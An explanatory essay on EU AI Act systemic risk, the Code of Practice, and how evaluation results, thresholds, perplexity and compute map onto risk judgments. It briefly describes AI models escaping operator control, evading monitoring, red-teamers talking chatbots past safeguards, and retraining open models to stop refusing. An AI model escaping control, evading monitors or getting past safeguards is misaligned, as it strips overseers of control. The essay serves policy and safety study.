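# Systemic risk indicators in EU regulation of general-purpose AI, and how model evaluation results are mapped onto them

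## What EU law asks of the most capable AI models

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Companies that sell or give away the most capable of these models in the EU must test them, and assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they pose. A voluntary companion to the Act, the Code of Practice, sets out a way to do this. Companies that follow it commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

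If a model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, that score alone is not enough to judge whether the risk to the Union is acceptable. The judgment also depends on how hard the tasks were, whether the people likely to misuse the model could have managed without it, how well the likely targets defend themselves, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is too much. A "systemic risk indicator" is an observable result that people use as a sign of how large a systemic risk is. The first draft of the Code used that term. The final Code does not, but providers still have to get from a test result to a judgment about risk.

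### What counts as a systemic risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems and products. This includes the language model behind a chatbot but not a chess program. The provider is the company or person that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, whether for payment or for free. Providers based outside the EU are also covered and have to appoint a representative inside it.

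Only some of these models fall under the rules on systemic risk, mostly because of how much computation was used to train them. Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk, and nearly every phrase in the definition affects testing.

The AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A full statement of a systemic risk therefore needs both quantities, and a score on a hacking test does not provide either.

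The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. The word "specific" also implies a comparison. If a person could do the same damage with a search engine, it would be odd to call the risk specific to advanced AI. It is unclear whether the comparison should include older AI models. If a year-old model that anyone can download already gives an attacker most of the help a new one would, then on one reading little of the risk is specific to the new model, because it adds little. On another reading the whole risk counts, because the older model was itself among the most advanced when it came out. The definition is compatible with both readings, and a company that tests a new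 model against last year's models will find much less added risk than one that tests it against no AI at all.

The definition also requires "a significant impact on the Union market", though the Act's list of definitions has no entry for "significant". The impact can come from the models' reach or from negative effects on people's fundamental rights, on public health, on safety and security, or on society in general, so it is not limited to prices and competition. The market wording probably reflects the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a test that a company runs before release can count as evidence even if no harm has occurred.

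Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider, through the companies that build the model into their products, to the people who use those products. The phrase clearly covers a flaw that a thousand products inherit from one model, though it less obviously covers a single group that uses a model to help make a weapon. Still, it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to exclude that danger, and the Code treats it as a systemic risk.

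### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk, in addition to the paperwork required of every general-purpose provider. They must "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. They must also have adequate cybersecurity to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and intrusion, a duty that does not cover the model's own hacking ability.

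Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and to assess systemic risks. Its only guidance on how evaluation results should inform conclusions about risk is that providers must do adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

The Act sets more specific requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, its category for AI in sensitive uses, than for general-purpose models. Article 9 requires that high-risk systems be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and that the provider judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 55 sets no metrics or thresholds for general-purpose models and doesn't mention acceptability, so these details come from the Code.

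### The Code of Practice

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that spell out the duties on general-purpose models. The resulting code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider. The third, on safety and security, is the only one that deals with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it matters only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

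Experts from outside the Commission wrote the Code of Practice, and the Commission appointed independent specialists to chair the drafting groups. The work took nine months, according to the chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) puts the number of experts behind the whole Code at thirteen. Nine of them are named on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

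The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the chapter measure by measure. A company that signs the code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that describes its procedures and its criteria for accepting risk, including the risk tiers it will use for its models. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, estimates in numbers or words how probable and severe the harm is, and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its findings and reasoning.

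In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that chapter optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. The public list doesn't show which of the smaller firms signed it, so it is unclear how many of the 21 did. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 (Outlook Business, 2025) and was still missing from the list a year later. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing.

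Article 55 applies to these companies whether or not they sign the Code, but signing changes how a provider shows that it complies. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers must explain what measures they take instead, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

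Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, as the Code's opening statement of objectives also states. Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body has drawn up at the Commission's request. Only such a standard brings a presumption of conformity, under which the law treats the provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, which helps signatories but less than a presumption would. A provider could carry out every measure in the safety chapter and still face a finding that its evaluation of a particular risk fell short of Article 55.

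### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but its parts take effect in stages. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). They applied without enforcement for the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute).

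The EU AI Office took up its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, although the EU had just postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026).

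It started using them quickly. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions concern the quality of a company's assessments as well as whether its documents are in order.

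### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Signatories have to search broadly for systemic risks, drawing on past incidents, expert advice and what they know about their own model. Whatever that search turns up, an appendix to the safety chapter names four risks that they must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it easier for somebody to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the consequences worse.
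- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The risks from weapons, hacking and manipulation depend mainly on what a person could do with the model's help, so evidence about the model's abilities is highly informative. Loss of control depends both on whether the model can escape its operators' control and on whether it tends to behave that way, which is usually called its propensity. A test of ability doesn't measure how often the model will do so. Fundamental rights, which the Act's definition mentions by name, are not one of the four listed risks. The company assesses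 a threat to them if it falls under one of the four headings or if the company's wider search identifies it.

### The main kinds of model evaluation

The Code uses "model evaluation" to mean much more than exam-style tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 3.2 covers capabilities, propensities and real-world effects, and requires some open-ended testing for unanticipated properties. The methods it lists include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it. Evaluations rely mainly on four kinds of test, and hypothetical examples from cyber offence show how they differ.

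A question set is the type of evaluation most like a school exam. Evaluators might show the model several hundred pieces of code, ask which of four lines contains a security flaw, and have software score the answers as a percentage. Such tests cost little to run, and a company can repeat them on every new version of a model. But they mostly measure knowledge, and a model that can identify a flaw may not be able to exploit it.

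In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal. Evaluators might give it a command line and the address of a deliberately vulnerable server, and the model solves the task if it retrieves a secret string of text hidden on that server. The 60% in the opening example would be the share of servers that the model broke into. Agent tasks are much closer to real hacking, although a practice server usually has no security staff watching for intruders.

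Red-teaming is the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. People, or other models, act as hostile users and try to get past the model's safeguards. A team might spend a week trying to talk a chatbot into writing working ransomware, then report which tricks succeeded and how long each took to find. This measures the safeguards more than the model's ability, so a weak model with poor safeguards will fail badly even though it may be of little use to a criminal.

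Uplift studies compare people working with a model and people working without it. Researchers might randomly split forty programmers with no security training into two groups, let only one group use the model, and give both two days to break into the same practice network. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to the Act's idea of a risk "specific to" advanced models, because it directly compares results with and without the model. It is also slow and expensive, and the result depends on the participants, since a model that greatly helps beginners may not help experts at all.

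A provider could run all four methods on one model, for one risk, and get a percentage of questions, a percentage of servers, the number of hours until a safeguard failed, and a difference between two groups of people. The Code requires suitable methods but leaves the provider to decide which of these results should count most.

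## What a systemic risk indicator is

The term "systemic risk indicator" entered the Code in November 2024, when the chairs of the drafting groups published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024). Under the draft, companies would first work out the pathways from a model to a systemic risk and the probability of each. Sub-Measure 9.2 then required them to identify the capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk that make those pathways possible, and to "provide systemic risk indicators for each of these elements".

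Several other duties depended on these indicators. Under Sub-Measure 9.4, a company had to estimate when it would develop a model that "triggers the systemic risk indicators". Measure 12 required it to map "each systemic risk indicator or tier of severity" to the safeguards it would put in place. The indicators also affected how detailed its report on a model had to be, and how strong a case it needed to release a model that had failed the company's own conditions.

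The draft Code never defines "systemic risk indicator". Under its opening statement, terms have the same meaning as in the AI Act unless the Code indicates otherwise. But the Act defines only "systemic risk", and it uses "indicators" to mean criteria for deciding which models the law covers. The draft also has "Key Performance Indicators", which were meant to show whether a company had kept a commitment, not how dangerous its model was. One example is the number of days the company took to report an incident.

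Nobody seems to have pressed the question of what an indicator is during the consultation. The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the feedback form for the draft, included questions on whether "severity" was the right word and what the tiers should be, but none on this. In its comments on Sub-Measure 9.2, the app developers' trade group ACT (2024) wanted to limit the indicators to those that are "foreseeable and reasonably related to the intended use cases". That wording suits risks, and ACT made the same request about them almost word for word, but it is an odd way to describe a score on a hacking test. ACT apparently took "indicator" to mean "risk". This is only one response, but ACT had gone through the draft clause by clause.

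### A quantity, a line or a warning

The draft's wording fits at least three meanings. Safeguards had to be "proportional to systemic risk indicators or tiers of severity", which only makes sense if an indicator can be higher or lower. Financial supervisors use the word this way. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system, publishes a "composite indicator of systemic stress". ESRB (2026) starts from 15 measures of stress in five parts of the financial system, such as bond markets and banks. It replaces each reading with its rank among all the readings of that measure, scaled from 0 to 1, and averages the three measures for each part. The result goes up and down, and no particular value counts as the indicator. If AI indicators work like this, the share of practice servers that a model breaks into is an indicator, and a rise from 40% to 50% calls for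 somewhat stronger safeguards.

A model can't "trigger" a percentage, so Sub-Measure 9.4 reads more naturally if an indicator is a condition that a model either meets or doesn't, such as breaking into more than half of the servers. Measure 12 supports this reading because it treats indicators and tiers as alternatives. The drafting principles at the front of the document also support it, because they suggest "if-then" requirements, where certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain capability.

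An indicator could also be an early warning. Sub-Measure 9.4 is titled "Forecasting risks", and the point of forecasting is presumably to have safeguards ready in time. For that purpose, a good indicator is one that a model triggers well before it becomes dangerous. The text supports this meaning less, since it requires a forecast of when a model will trigger the indicator but doesn't say that the indicator itself must be predictive.

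Suppose a company has decided that a model needs much stronger safeguards once it can break into 65% of the servers, and its new model breaks into 60%. If the indicator is a quantity, the company must already have better safeguards than it needed at 40%. If it is a threshold at 65%, the company doesn't have to do anything yet. If it is a warning that the company has set at 40%, the company should have started work on the safeguards some time ago. An AI Office official with only the draft could not have told the company which of these was right.

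The simplest solution is to use "indicator" for the quantity and "threshold" for the cutoff value. An early warning is then a second, lower threshold on the same indicator.

### Indicators and the terms around them

People often use "indicator" loosely to mean the source of a risk, a test result, a threshold, a tier or an estimate of the risk itself. The table shows how these differ, with the example of an imaginary company worried that criminals will use its model to attack hospitals.

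| Term | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Risk source | The model's ability to break into computer networks |
| Indicator | The share of practice servers that the model breaks into |
| Measurement | 60%, in a March test of one version of the model |
| Threshold | 65% |
| Tier | "Can break into ordinary company networks without expert help" |
| Risk estimate | A 2% chance per year of attacks that do more than €500 million of damage |

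Any of these can change while others stay the same. If the testers give the model more time on each server, the measurement might rise to 70%, even though the model is no more capable. Moving the company's threshold to 75% does not make hospitals safer. If hospitals replace their oldest software, the risk estimate falls while the model still scores 60%.

A tier describes a level of danger, and a threshold is a value on one test that a company may use to decide whether a model belongs in that tier. Once models can break into every practice server, the company will need harder servers and a new threshold, but it can keep the tier. It may also want more than one indicator for a tier, such as the server test and a study of how much the model helps beginners.

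Oliver and colleagues separated some of these clearly and others less clearly. They sorted capabilities and propensities into tiers of "severity", then asked in a note whether that word might cause confusion, given that the Act treats risk as a combination of severity and probability. Their list of risk sources also includes many factors outside the model, such as how a company releases it, the balance between attackers and defenders, and "societal vulnerability". Sub-Measure 9.2 required an indicator for every source that a company identified, and testing the model would not provide one for some of these sources. An indicator of how vulnerable hospitals are, for example, might be the share of them that run outdated software, which a company would have to get from somebody else.

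### Key risk indicators

Other industries have long had a more precise version of the idea. Banks, for example, track "key risk indicators" such as the number of failed trades or the rate at which staff leave. A rise in either may mean that losses are coming, though neither is itself a loss. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the concept to AI a few months after the first draft of the Code came out.

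They define a key risk indicator as a measurable signal that serves as a proxy for a risk. Their main example is a model's performance on particular tasks. They pair it with a "key control indicator", a measurable signal of how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own.

The link between the two is the company's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Write *k* for the value of the risk indicator, *c* for the value of the control indicator, and *R*(*k*, *c*) for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. This remaining risk goes up as the model becomes more capable and down as the safeguards improve. The company has to keep

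*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the tolerance. For a given capability and tolerance, there is therefore a minimum quality of safeguards, and fixing any two of the three determines the third. If the company can't reach that minimum, Campos and colleagues say it must put development on hold until it can. They also point out that developers have few safeguards against the most serious harms, so in practice the main thing they can adjust is how capable the model is.

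Their illustration, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. If a model reaches 60% on it, the company must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Here 60% is a threshold, not a result as in the hospital example. Security level 3 comes from a scale for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Protecting the weights would not stop a criminal from using the model through an ordinary paid account, so a real rule would also need a control indicator for misuse by customers. Campos and colleagues suggest some elsewhere, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past the safeguards. They acknowledge that linking a capability score to a probability of damage is still difficult. The formula also depends on how well the company knows *R*,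 and estimating *R* is a separate problem.

Even so, the pairing fills a gap in the first draft of the Code. Measure 12 mapped indicators to safeguards, but not to how well those safeguards had to perform. A company could have written "we will filter dangerous requests" in its framework without saying how many the filter had to catch. It would have had to test the filter later and report the results, but without a preset target to judge them against.

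Companies' own frameworks have much the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds on their risk indicators. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. None set a measurable target for the safeguards that prevent misuse. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was one of the better examples. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. SaferAI staff graded the companies against SaferAI's own framework, so low scores partly reflect differences in how companies organised their documents, but readers can check whether a threshold includes a number without accepting the rest of SaferAI's framework.

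Campos and colleagues also propose that companies monitor indicators outside the model, such as how often criminals use AI or how good the tools around it have become. In the hospital example, better hacking tools could make a model more dangerous months after the company tested it. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this kind of monitoring.

### What a usable definition contains

For two people to apply an indicator in the same way, its definition needs to cover the quantity, the test and its conditions, the threshold, the treatment of uncertainty, and the action that follows. For the imaginary company, the full version might look like this:

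- **Quantity:** the share of 50 practice servers that the model breaks into.
- **Test and conditions:** the model gets a command line, standard hacking tools and ten hours per server, and the testers use a version that doesn't refuse to hack.
- **Threshold:** 65%.
- **Uncertainty:** the company treats the threshold as reached if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is at 65% or above.
- **Action:** the company doesn't release the model until its filters stop at least 99 of 100 attempts to get help with hacking, and until its security could keep organised criminals from stealing the weights.

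The rule on uncertainty decides the outcome in this example. A model that breaks into 30 of the 50 servers scores 60%, which is under the threshold. But with so few servers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, and because the upper end is over the threshold, the company has to act. If the same model had scored 60% on 500 servers, the interval would run from about 56% to 64%, and the company could go ahead. A rule based on the upper end therefore gives the company a reason to run a bigger test, which a rule based on the score alone would not.

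This interval accounts only for chance in which servers were included in the test, not for testers failing to get the best out of the model, which is often the bigger worry. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to aim for an upper bound on what the model can do, try as hard as a real attacker would, and repeat the tests as people find better ways of using the model.

Without a specified action, the company has a statistic but no rule for responding to it. Sub-Measure 12.3 of the first draft required companies to state where no adequate safeguard existed yet for a given indicator or tier. In that case, the only available action may be to hold the model back.

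The chairs also wanted the Code's detailed requirements to be specific, hard to circumvent and free of unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics". That aim is in tension with the use of indicators, because an indicator is always a proxy. Evaluators count attacks on practice servers, for example, to estimate the risk to real ones. An indicator's usefulness depends on how well it tracks the risk, which a complete definition doesn't establish.

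### Refusals, users and incidents

Some common statistics would be easy to define in this way and still make doubtful indicators of risk.

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Like a red-teaming result, it is a poor measure of danger unless one also knows what the model can do. A model that refuses 99% of hacking requests may still be dangerous if it can disable a hospital's computer systems in the remaining 1%. Stelling and colleagues give a refusal rate above 99% as an example of a threshold for safeguards, which seems the right use for it. Using it as a risk indicator would also be circular, because good safeguards would raise the refusal rate, and the resulting low risk rating would seem to justify weaker safeguards. The refusal rate is even less informative for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain such a model until it stops refusing.

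The number of users is a different kind of indicator. The first draft listed it among the sources of risk, so the source and the indicator are almost the same. How much it matters depends on the risk. A threshold on user numbers would make sense for a model that subtly manipulates people, because such a model does more harm with 200 million users than with 2 million. User numbers would be a poor guide to the risk of attacks on hospitals, since one capable criminal group is enough to carry them out. They are therefore most useful alongside another indicator, as a sign of how far a harm could spread.

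Incident counts are useful because they record actual harm. Campos and colleagues suggest tracking them after release, partly as a check on companies that were too optimistic beforehand. If the number of real cyberattacks carried out with the model's help exceeds a set limit, the company has to add safeguards even if its earlier tests looked fine. But incident counts only register harm after it has happened, and they are close to useless for rare disasters. If attacks of a certain kind happen independently at a constant average rate of three a year, there is still a 5% chance of a year with none. So one year without attacks can't rule out a rate of nearly three a year, let alone confirm that the chance of a disaster is below 1%.

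The incident count also depends on how hard the company looks. A simple threshold would penalise a company that reads its logs carefully, because it will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Counting near misses helps with the shortage of data, and the first draft proposed that companies report them along with serious incidents. But near misses are even easier to overlook, so including them makes the count depend more on how hard the company looks.

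### Perplexity

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a recent example of a precise indicator from outside EU law. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal perplexity figures for its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

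Language models learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of a text. In a perplexity test, the model reads text that it has not seen before and assigns a probability *p* to each fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* over all *N* fragments is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that number:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ and perplexity = *e*ᴸ.

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If those losses use natural logarithms, as the formula does, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

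Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not go past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This is close to the scheme of Campos and colleagues, with perplexity as the risk indicator and the monitoring milestone as the control indicator. Perplexity also meets most requirements for a usable definition. It has an exact formula, the test can include enough text that chance hardly affects the result, a threshold is easy to set, and Pachocki specified what should happen when a model reaches it.

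The conditions are harder to standardise. OpenAI has used its own private code as the test text since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic also uses its own code. Their figures are therefore not comparable, although people can compare how fast each one falls. A shared test text would solve this, but it would have to stay secret, or models might learn it in training.

The more serious problem is that two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in capability. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. On 4 December, Kaplan replied to the proposal on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it for limits,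 the first being that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives figures for several OpenAI models, with Anthropic's own index of general capability in the last column.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
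| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 is even stronger evidence against the proposal, because it has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The index doesn't measure danger either, since it covers general ability rather than hacking or weapons in particular, but it does at least measure the finished model.

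Kaplan also objects that, once a limit existed, companies could shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. They would also have a reason to focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous route. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a company could game the limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it rests on a concrete number.

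Pachocki had anticipated some of this. Larsen and colleagues count four difficulties that he listed himself, including progress outside pretraining and the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on. He also never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right.

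In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Ivanov estimates that among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, though Ivanov doubts we can assume it does, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

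Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies will find these harder to define than perplexity, and the results will be less exact. But a model that can evade monitoring is dangerous in itself, and a rough test of that ability may be more useful to a regulator than a precise loss figure.

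## Indicators that decide which models the law covers

A company has to assess systemic risks only if its model is one of what the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

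A classification indicator helps to settle whether the duties apply to a model at all, while a risk indicator in a company's risk assessment helps to judge how dangerous the model is. A set of university-level science questions may be a good way to pick out the most advanced models, though it reveals little about the threat to hospitals. A classification indicator that wrongly includes a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous model, the company has no duty to carry out the assessment that might have revealed the danger.

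Classification is also relative, because a model's status depends partly on what its competitors have released.

### The compute presumption

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. In late 2024 the European Commission estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. The article gives no other numerical threshold and doesn't name any benchmarks.

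Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the computation used to produce synthetic training data. Compute is a rough measure, but companies have to reserve the hardware in advance, so they can work out the total before the model exists, which they can't do with a benchmark score.

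Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. This deadline can fall before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the Commission's guidelines. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must also finalise its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of the notification. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine providers that break the rules on general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

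### How a provider can contest it

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. It would have a good case if, for example, it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a failed training run and the resulting model was much less capable than its competitors' older models.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), showing that a company has mitigated a model's systemic risk is not enough to escape the systemic-risk classification. That seems right, because otherwise a company could use its safeguards to avoid the duties and then weaken those safeguards.

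It is less clear what the provider has to prove. Article 52 describes a model that has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk, whereas Orrick describes the provider as rebutting the presumption that the model has those capabilities. These two readings would require quite different evidence. To show that a model isn't among the most advanced, the provider could compare its benchmark scores with those of the leading models. To show that a leading model poses no systemic risk, the provider would need something close to the full risk assessment it was presumably trying to avoid. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as "the most advanced", so even the benchmark comparison is hard to plan for.

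### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also decide to classify a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office.

The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute, and the kinds of input and output that the model handles. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, scalability and access to tools. The last criteria concern how widely people use the model. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The annex also lists the number of registered end-users,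 but sets no threshold.

Ten thousand businesses is not a large number for a popular chatbot, but reaching it creates a presumption on only one criterion and doesn't automatically put a model in the class. The Commission still has to decide, and Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

### A threshold that has not moved

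Legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 calls it "initial", and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update it, and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can amend Annex XIII in the same way.

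As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used either power. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission seems to have adopted no delegated act on the subject since.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, and wanted providers to have a way to rebut the presumption. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, the Commission still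 had not committed to an update, and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the Code was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. In an accompanying statement, the chairs who drafted it worried that the rules could cover more providers than that, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one company can release a dozen models above the threshold. Still, a procedure that suits a leading developer with a large safety team may be a poor fit for a firm that trains a middling model on hardware that has become cheap.

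The chairs suggested raising the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and considering thresholds based on measures other than compute, such as capability. They also wanted the Commission to state that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold would remove many unremarkable models from the class, but the Commission would still need another indicator to catch efficient models that reach the frontier with less compute.

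### A score for "most advanced"

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked 15 outside experts for ideas on how to classify models and published six of their studies in October 2025. It expects the studies to inform policy, but they represent the experts' views, not the Commission's (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) comes closest to supplying the "indicators and benchmarks" of Article 51. It proposes six public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond consist of multiple-choice questions, which are much harder in GPQA-diamond. MATH-level-5 contains difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The last two are subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning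 problems.

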